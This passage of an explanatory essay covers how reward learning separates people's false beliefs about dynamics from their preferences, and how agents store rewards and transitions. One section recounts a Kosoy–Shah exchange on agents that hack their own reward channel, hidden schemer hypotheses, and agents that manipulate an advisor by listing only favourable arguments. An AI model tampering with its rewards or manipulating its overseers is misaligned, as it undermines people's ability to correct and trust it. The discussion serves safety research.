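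Assumptions have to fill this gap. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is false when people misunderstand the world. If the robot really slips 5 percent of the time, a program that assumes rational expectations will treat Ben as if he were Ana and overestimate tenfold how much he minds a spill. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. If many drivers wrongly thought that a tunnel was slow, a method that assumed their beliefs were correct could infer that they disliked tunnels.

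Even if we assume people's beliefs are correct, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward function. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well but make different actions optimal once the dynamics change. Economists often deal with this by assuming a fixed reward for one action in each state, such as zero for not buying anything. If that assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data just as well, but its predictions for a new situation may be wrong.

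### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) splits the problem into two steps. The first takes a person's actions in tasks with known goals and searches for beliefs about the dynamics that would make those actions sensible. The second uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

In the kitchen, the robot could start with cold water, since it knows that a spill loses 10 points. The short route saves 2 points, so anyone who chooses it must believe that the chance of a slip is below 0.2. Ana takes the short route and Ben takes the long one. The robot also knows that each of them would give up at most 50 points to remove the risk of an oil spill, so it can infer that Ana puts the harm of an oil spill above 50/0.2 = 250 points and that Ben puts it below 250.

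One task is rarely enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because the program could explain any action by supposing the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also try assuming that people are wrong only about which action does what, so any effect a person expects from one action is one that some available action could really have.

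They tested the method on simulated people in a grid who had false beliefs. A standard method that assumed the people's beliefs were correct failed to learn the reward, while theirs recovered it accurately. A program that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. They see this as consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

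Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then worked out where a player expected each command to take the craft, and replaced the command with the one that would really take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

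This is only indirect evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs, because nobody could check what they believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might have helped the players regardless of their beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. A program would then mistake a limit on planning for a false belief.

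The known tasks must also involve the same hazard as the unknown one. The robot can learn what someone believes about slipping by watching them carry water, but not whether they know that mixing acid and bleach releases chlorine.

### Separating what people see from what they expect

The Bradley–Terry formula, as engineers usually apply it, adds up only the rewards within each clip. But a person judging an unfinished clip probably also considers what will happen next. Rahtz and colleagues instructed their contractors to do this, and the contractors gave low ratings to an agent that was merely close to an edge.

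*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. If the robot loses 1 point per step, the totals are −1 and −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip. Someone who thinks the edge is a dead end will choose the second clip, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will choose the first.

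Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

The sum covers the steps in the clip, and V is the further reward that the person expects after the last state, rightly or wrongly. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points and is 5 steps from the start. After two steps towards it, 3 steps remain, so that clip scores −2 + (10 − 3) = 5. After the step to the edge, 6 steps remain, so that clip scores −1 + (10 − 6) = 3. But a person who thinks the grid wraps around expects only 1 more step after reaching the edge, so for them the clip scores −1 + (10 − 1) = 8. The two people share the same r but choose differently because their values of V differ. A program can estimate both functions from a person's choices and then plan with r and its own knowledge of the dynamics.

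Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. Some reward function must describe the person's preferences between complete futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Then, even if the person's beliefs are false, at least one pair of r and V fits their choices, and in every pair that fits, r ranks complete futures as the person would.

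The method can do this because clips show results as well as actions. If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on what happened during the clips.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated people who had the same goal on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. A real person spending five seconds on each comparison would take about 21 hours. Learning was much slower when V was large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

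This is a problem for learning about catastrophes, because a person who foresees one will give the states before it a very low V. The faster kind of comparison also can't be used to ask people directly whether a poisoning is bad, since a clip in which a child is poisoned and one in which the child stays well cannot end in the same state. People would have to compare two clips that both end in a poisoning, such as one with a short exposure to the gas and one with a long exposure.

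The second assumption also requires the person to imagine a future in which the effects of any clip eventually fade. Someone who thinks that an action leads to Heaven or Hell forever violates this requirement. Marklund and Van Roy handle some such violations by adding fictitious states to the model, but the person must still give every final state a finite value.

People may also judge clips by how far each action falls short of the best one available, which Marklund and Van Roy call *cumulative advantage*. A person who believed that the grid wrapped around would then judge stepping off the left edge to be the best move, and the program would assign reward to the move itself. When people with false beliefs choose this way, none of the scoring rules that Marklund and Van Roy compare recovers the right reward. Their experiments used only simulated people, so they don't show which rule real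 people follow.

### Errors in the learner's own models

The learner may have false beliefs too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an agent that cannot see parts of the state, such as a user's goals or mood, and has to infer them with a learned model. People compare two stretches of behaviour, and the agent estimates the reward from these comparisons and its own reconstruction of what happened in each stretch.

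They prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the reward. One part of this limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part that comes from the faulty model does not. More comparisons therefore can't make up for a poor model of the dynamics, even if the people making them understand the world perfectly.

The proof also requires earlier errors to shrink over time. At each step, the agent's faulty model adds error to its estimate of the current state, and the earlier error is multiplied by at most a number α. The guarantee holds only if α is below 1. The total error is then at most 1/(1 − α) times the error added in one step, which is twice as much if α is 0.5 and ten times as much if α is 0.9. Under Zolnouri and Cayci's definition, α is at least 1 whenever there are two states from which the same action can never lead to a common next state. If a poisoning is permanent, the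 poisoned and unpoisoned states are such a pair, so the guarantee does not cover irreparable harm.

The learner's model of the person will never be perfect either. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in this model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But they had to construct this case deliberately, by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the points in the data.

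Under a further assumption, they proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The average is taken over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of the person's choices respond to changes in the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error proportionally. In tests with simulated biases and with human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

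For catastrophes, though, c may be tiny, because people almost always avoid them whatever the exact size of the harm. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes a choice between a safe action and one that does 10 points of harm, c is at most 0.000045. Then 2/c is at least about 44,000, so even a very small error in the model leaves the reward almost unconstrained.

### Changing the situation or asking

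Observing people in varied situations can separate wishes from beliefs if one of the two is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which economists could assume that servers wanted to win the game, and so infer what the players believed about how serve direction affected their chances. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify a person's rewards up to a constant. But to use this result, the learner has to know what the person believes about both environments.

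Without that knowledge, even many different situations may not help. Suppose Ben overestimates every chance of a slip tenfold and minds every kind of spill a tenth as much as Ana does. They will make the same choice for every cargo on every floor where the real chance of a slip is at most 10 percent. On more slippery floors their choices can differ, because Ben's estimate cannot go above 100 percent.

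The problem doesn't arise when an outcome is certain, because people have nothing to predict. Ana would give up 500 points to stop a spill that was otherwise certain, and Ben would not. Labeling a clip that already shows the spill doesn't require prediction either. When people may misunderstand the dynamics, asking them to judge finished outcomes is therefore a safer way to learn the reward than watching what they choose to do. The clip has to run until the harm is visible, though. Someone who doesn't know that chlorine is poisonous may see nothing wrong with a sink full of greenish gas, but will object to a clip that goes on to show a person struggling to breathe.

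People can also answer questions about imaginary choices. Schervish and colleagues describe hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment with known odds determines both the prize and the state of the world. The robot could ask people to imagine a device that makes the robot slip half the time. Ana would expect 500 points of harm from this device, and Ben would expect 50. Baccelli argues that every complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must go beyond actual choices in some way like this.

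The simplest method is to ask people what they expect. Economists have traditionally preferred to infer beliefs from bets, partly because people may not act on the beliefs they state. But a robot can use both what people say and what they choose. If Ben says the robot slips half the time, and he would give up as many as 50 points to remove the risk of a spill, the robot can work out that he puts the harm of a spill at 100 points.

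The robot can also apply the information test to the person it is learning from. If it tells Ben that it slips only 5 percent of the time, and he believes it, he will expect 5 points of harm instead of 50. He will still choose the long route, because the short one saves only 2 points, so his original choice was right even though he overestimated how often the robot slips. If the long route is closed, he will now give up at most 5 points for a lid, and the robot can infer from that limit how much he minds a spill.

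If the robot can't ask anyone, it can keep both explanations and avoid any action that would be a serious mistake under either. On the new floor, where the chance of a slip is 0.01, the long route loses 1 point if the person is like Ben, while the short route loses 8 if the person is like Ana.

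## Where reward and dynamics become one unknown

The boundary between T and R depends partly on how the problem is formulated, although the information test treats them as two separate things an agent can be wrong about. Adding a state can turn an unknown reward into an unknown transition, which suggests that ignorance of reward and ignorance of dynamics are the same kind of ignorance.

### Splitting a state in two

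Suppose a robot knows that pouring descaler onto bleach cleans the sink and, with probability 0.3, sends gas to a child. It doesn't know whether the people in the house mind. The reward for the gas reaching the child is either 0 or −1,000, and the robot considers both equally likely. The argument that this is really ignorance of the dynamics has four steps:

1. Replace the state "gas has reached the child" with two states, "gas has reached the child, which is fine" and "gas has reached the child, which is terrible". Their rewards are 0 and −1,000, and the robot knows both.
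2. The robot now knows every reward. It is unsure only which of the two states pouring can lead to, and where an action leads is by definition part of the dynamics.
3. The best choice stays the same. In the original description, pouring is worth 10 − 0.3 × 500 = −140. In the new one, it is worth 10 under one possibility and 10 − 300 = −290 under the other, which also averages −140. The same holds for every other policy.
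4. If a distinction never changes what an agent should do, it is only a matter of description.

Under the new description, pouring the gas must lead to the same state every time. The robot must consider two possible rules, one under which the gas always leads to the harmless state and one under which it always leads to the terrible one. If it treated each pour as a separate coin toss, it would face a different problem, because seeing one outcome would not help it predict the next.

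The trick can also work in reverse. Robot A doesn't know how often it slips on the short route. If its job ends once it crosses the kitchen, an engineer can leave slipping out of the description and give the short route an unknown average reward instead. Such rewriting is routine. Kosoy remarks in a footnote that a reward may depend on the state, the action or the next state, and that redefining the states converts any of these forms into another.

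### Three theories that merge them

Some theories treat the two unknowns as one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, receives an observation and a reward after each action. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts both, so it has no separate reward function to learn. Cohen and colleagues work in the same tradition and define an environment as a single probability distribution over observations and rewards.

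In one example, the agent observes nothing. At each time step, it earns 1 point if it correctly outputs "prime" or "composite" for that step's number, and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets step 91 wrong doesn't know some arithmetic. An engineer could put that arithmetic into R, as a rule for scoring answers, or into T, as a counter that moves between prime states and composite states with known rewards. The agent's experience provides no evidence for one version over the other.

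In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the goal, which sets the reward, as a parameter θ and proves that a planner can treat θ as a part of the state that the robot cannot see. A kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 possible goals becomes a problem with 10,000 combined states. The robot knows the reward of each combined state but not which one it is in, much as it might not know that there is bleach in the sink.

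The merged problem can be very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the planner has to consider every rule by which a person might turn a goal into an action. With 10 possible goals and 4 possible actions, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or about a million.

The third example concerns tampering. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls a state *corrupt* if neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable there. Suppose a robot's owner awards it points by pressing buttons on a tablet, and the robot could press them itself. Under one hypothesis about R, the points the robot awards itself are as good as any others, and under another they are worthless.

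Kosoy replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0, the lowest possible. Both hypotheses now have the same reward function and differ only in T, specifically in whether pressing the buttons leads to a normal state or into the trap. Delegative reinforcement learning can then handle tampering like any other trap, by leaving the action to the advisor.

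Unlike splitting a state, treating the reward in corrupt states as 0 changes the problem, because the true reward there may be higher. The proof shows that a guarantee for the altered problem still holds for the real one, because an agent does at least as well in the real problem. Kosoy also assumes that there is always a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption, so an agent loses very little by staying away from corrupt states.

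The method covers only part of what an agent may not know about the reward. Kosoy requires any two hypotheses to assign the same reward to a situation that is uncorrupt under both. The theorem doesn't apply if, under both hypotheses, nobody has touched the tablet, but poisoning is bad under only one. The advisor must also never cause corruption or enter a trap. Kosoy calls these requirements on the advisor unrealistic for people, since they assume someone who can already avoid any catastrophe. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute Kosoy was associated with, mentions a later variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not mitigate alone.

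### Kosoy and Shah on intentional disasters

In *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) summarised the work on delegation and questioned its focus on traps. Shah thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and worried much more about a system that did so intentionally because it was working against people. Kosoy replied that most "intentional" catastrophes can be regarded as due to ignorance.

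In Kosoy's first example, an agent that hacks its own reward channel seems to be acting against its designers, but it can also be seen as having a false model of corruption, since it counts the hacked points as real. In the second, one of the many hypotheses an agent weighs describes a schemer. This hypothesis predicts everything correctly until a critical moment, then makes a false prediction that leads the agent to do something irreversible. Although the schemer intends the harm, the agent's only mistake is trusting a false hypothesis. Kosoy argued that delegation solves both problems, because the agent would leave the critical action to its advisor.

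Shah found this broadly plausible but pointed out that the agent in the paper has a fixed reward function and cannot learn a better one. Kosoy replied that the zero-reward trap keeps the agent out of corrupt states, so it doesn't need to learn what is good there. Shah agreed that nobody should explore a state such as one in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards.

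Shah then objected that the agent must start with the right hypotheses, and that this seems to be the main difficulty. Kosoy thought giving an agent suitable hypotheses would be no harder for safety than for capability. A system powerful enough to cause or prevent an existential catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of a world that includes people, so modelling the advisor as well would add little difficulty. Shah was not convinced, and expected far more hypotheses to describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Even if Kosoy is right about such powerful systems, the reply doesn't help with a household robot whose hypotheses leave out so much that it could poison someone.

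Another objection was that the advisor may not recognise a dangerous device. Shah imagined an AI that has learned to maximise paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that an advisor would not do something weird and complicated without understanding it, so the agent could not do it either.

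To keep this from restricting the agent too much, Kosoy suggested that advisors record their reasoning in a kind of diary before acting on a complicated plan. The agent would then have to justify its own plans in the diary with an explanation that the advisor could have written and would find convincing. Kosoy conceded that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could list only the arguments for a plan. A form of debate might strengthen the defence.

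Shah also asked whether the scheme is any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the existing version more or less does this with fewer reviews, and that a future version would instead limit how far the agent's policy departs from the advisor's. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that such a limit is unreliable for an advanced agent if it keeps the agent close only to a program's predictions of a trusted policy.

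Whether Kosoy's claim is right depends on what the agent would do with the missing knowledge. A robot that presses its own reward buttons is ignorant in the ordinary sense if it would stop on learning that the points are worthless to its owner. But a robot may correctly predict that its owner will object and press the buttons anyway, because its program never uses such objections to correct R̂. That robot is still ignorant of the reward as defined here, because its R̂ is wrong, but telling it about the error will not help until engineers change the program. Kosoy's claim fits least well in the cases where language models judged a booking to be wrong and then confirmed it.

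### Who can tell the two states apart

The argument from splitting a state fails at its last step, because two descriptions can imply the same action now but differ in where the agent could find the missing information.

Suppose the two versions of "gas has reached the child" look alike to the robot, with the same gas and the same coughing. The robot never sees the reward, so it can't learn it through practice. If it starts out thinking the two versions are equally likely, it will still think so after a thousand poisonings. But it could find out whether the mixture gives off gas by testing it in a sealed tube.

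A person's answer can help the robot tell the two states apart. Suppose a person asked about the gas says "terrible" 90 percent of the time if it is terrible and 10 percent of the time if it is fine. One answer of "terrible" moves the robot's odds that the gas is terrible from 1:1 to 9:1. People can often explain the dynamics too, as a chemist could here, but the robot cannot learn the reward from the physical world alone.

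Kosoy's other work confirms this. An essay of Kosoy's, summarised by Shah, discusses *imperceptible rewards*, which an agent can never learn because they depend on parts of the state it cannot observe. Kosoy proposes allowing only rewards that depend on differences the agent could detect by some experiment. Under this rule, a reward could depend on the badness of a poisoning only if asking a person counted as an experiment.

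The advisor also has to meet a stronger assumption when only a person can see the reward. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, while the advisor knows both. Kosoy explains that the proof for this setting needs an advisor whose most likely action is the best one. If the agent can see the reward, the advisor only has to be safe and occasionally choose well.

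AIXI receives a reward with every observation, so two states with different rewards never look alike to it. This helps only if the reward signal is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one because of sensory errors or software bugs. Traditional methods do badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Richer data can sometimes correct the error, but if that data is human behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, the designer again depends on people for information about the reward.

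Unlike other sources of evidence, people can also choose to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, the person very slightly prefers paperclips.

If the person makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.02, but the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values of θ equally likely beforehand, it now estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, they are worth 1, but the robot concludes that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 points at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's production. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an earlier model also treated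 the goal as a hidden part of the state, but could not represent this incentive to teach because it treated the person as part of the environment.

### What stays the same

The two descriptions also differ in how far the robot can generalize from new information. Suppose 20 different actions around the house could expose the child to the gas. In the original description, they all depend on one unknown number, the reward for the gas reaching the child. In the split description, the robot has 20 unknown transitions. If someone tells it that one of them leads to the terrible state, it can correct the other 19 only if it already knows that all 20 have the same answer, and an engineer who programs in that link is in effect restoring the reward function.

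T and R also tend to change at different times. Waxing the kitchen floor changes only T, and an owner who decides that saving water matters more than a spotless sink changes only R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this difference even inside the combined state, where θ stays fixed while the rest of the state changes. An agent has to store T and R separately to reuse what it knows about one when the other changes.

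### Agents that cannot separate them

Q-values don't allow this, because a model-free robot has nowhere to enter a single new fact. Suppose the robot learns to clean sinks while the child is away and settles on a Q-value of 10 for pouring straight away. When the child comes home, the robot will keep pouring straight away until experience lowers that value.

A world model can have the same defect. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play chess, Go and Atari games with a model that predicts rewards, the value of a position and the program's own choice of moves. DeepMind did not train the model to predict the next screen or board. Such a model can treat two situations as the same if they have been equally valuable so far. If a household robot trained this kind of model where nobody minded fumes, the model might not represent fumes. In that case, if someone later added a penalty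 for fumes, there would be nothing in the model to attach it to.

### Tests that change only one of them

Researchers can use *revaluation tests* to find out how a learner stores T and R without looking inside it. They let it master a task, change only the rewards or only the transitions near the end, and see whether it then acts differently at the start.

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran such a test with people. In simplified form, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which gives 10 points. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which gives 1 point. After learning this, participants start from rooms 3 and 4 and discover either that rooms 5 and 6 have swapped rewards, or that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Participants then choose between rooms 1 and 2, which they have not revisited. Room 2 is now the better choice in both cases.

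| What the learner stores | Choice after the rewards change | Choice after the transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values only | room 1 (wrong) | room 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | room 2 (right) | room 1 (wrong) |
| Separate T and R, with planning | room 2 (right) | room 2 (right) |

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between the other two. For each state s, the learner stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each state s′ from there, with later visits discounted. It stores the rewards separately and combines them when it needs a value:

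V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Room 5 is two steps from room 1, so with γ at 0.99, M(1, 5) is 0.99² = 0.98 and room 1 is worth 9.8. When the rewards swap, the learner puts the new R into the formula, and room 1's value drops to 0.98 while room 2's rises to 9.8. When the transitions swap, the learner corrects M for rooms 3 and 4, but M(1, 5) stays at 0.98, so the learner still expects to reach room 5 from room 1.

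People adapted to both changes, but more reliably when the rewards had changed. This suggests they combine something like the successor representation with some planning. A robot that relied on the successor representation alone would adapt well when told that a familiar outcome is bad, but could miss a new danger several steps ahead.

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test for artificial agents that changes only a reward. A map has a goal at each end, worth 4 points on the left and 2 on the right. With γ at 0.97, the agent should go left unless the left goal is at least 23 steps further away than the right one. The left goal then drops to 1 point, and the agent trains for a while confined to a small area around that goal. The researchers then put the agent back in the middle of the map to see whether it goes right.

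A simple planner with separate estimates of the dynamics (T) and the reward (R) changed direction immediately, even when it learned ten times more slowly than usual. Q-learning lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps before it adapted, and a planner that updated only the value of its current square lost about 1,700. MuZero also fell short of the ideal in a version of a task where a car must drive up a hill.

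Storing reward and dynamics separately is not enough for an agent to adapt. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) compared three simple agents with world models. They did about equally well before the left goal's reward was lowered, but only one adapted afterward. Another updated only the value of its current square, so the lower value never spread beyond the area around the left goal. The third predicted two steps ahead assuming it would act as it had before, so its model mixed the dynamics with its old behavior. The two that failed mostly moved back and forth, and did worse than a model-free agent that still went left and collected the 1 point there.

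Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger systems that learn to predict both rewards and transitions from images. In a task that involved moving a jointed arm to one of two targets, both systems adapted poorly when one target's reward changed. Both keep learning from a store of past experience. Old records of the changed target contradict the new ones, but discarding all the old records makes the system forget the rest of the task.

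*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) solves this by discarding only old records that resemble the new ones. With this change, both systems came close to the best possible score. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead uses different models for different parts of the environment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from this line of work that planning with a world model does not ensure that an agent can revise one prediction while keeping the others.

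In all these tests, the agent discovers the new reward by going to the goal, which would be unacceptable if reaching it caused a poisoning. A person could label the outcome instead, but an agent that fails the test might store the label correctly and still head for the disaster from everywhere else on the map.

Many tests of adaptation don't separate changes in reward from changes in dynamics. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), lava at first takes away a point and ends the episode, and later becomes safe to walk on. This changes both at once, so an agent's failure to adapt would not show which one it had got wrong.

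*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to a comparison, using agents that control underground carbon dioxide storage. When an injector failed, an agent that retrained with a world model recovered quickly, while retraining without a model worked worse. When a leak changed the dynamics and also added a penalty, agents recovered well only with the best world models, and retraining without a model worked poorly throughout. No case changed only the penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra difficulty came from the reward.

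Another approach is to test the world model directly. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) scores a game-playing agent's predictions of rewards and of hazards separately, which could reveal an error before the agent acts on it.

Language-model agents also struggle after a change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments. Scores fell by about 36 points on the first affected task when the structure of the environment changed, and by about 37 when the agents' tools changed. Both changes affect what actions do, so the results give little evidence about how the same agents would respond to a new goal.

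There is some evidence that language models store facts in a form that would make revision easy. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) told models, for example, that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, and then asked how Alice and Carol are related. The models mostly stored the two links separately and combined them only when a question required it. When the researchers replaced part of a model's internal record of Beth with the matching part for someone called Eve, the model answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother.

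A planner with a separate T similarly stores single steps and joins them when it needs a prediction. The successor representation stores the joined result, so it goes out of date. But Qin and colleagues asked about relationships, not actions or rewards, so a model that can correct a family tree may still fail to change its plans when told that an outcome is bad.
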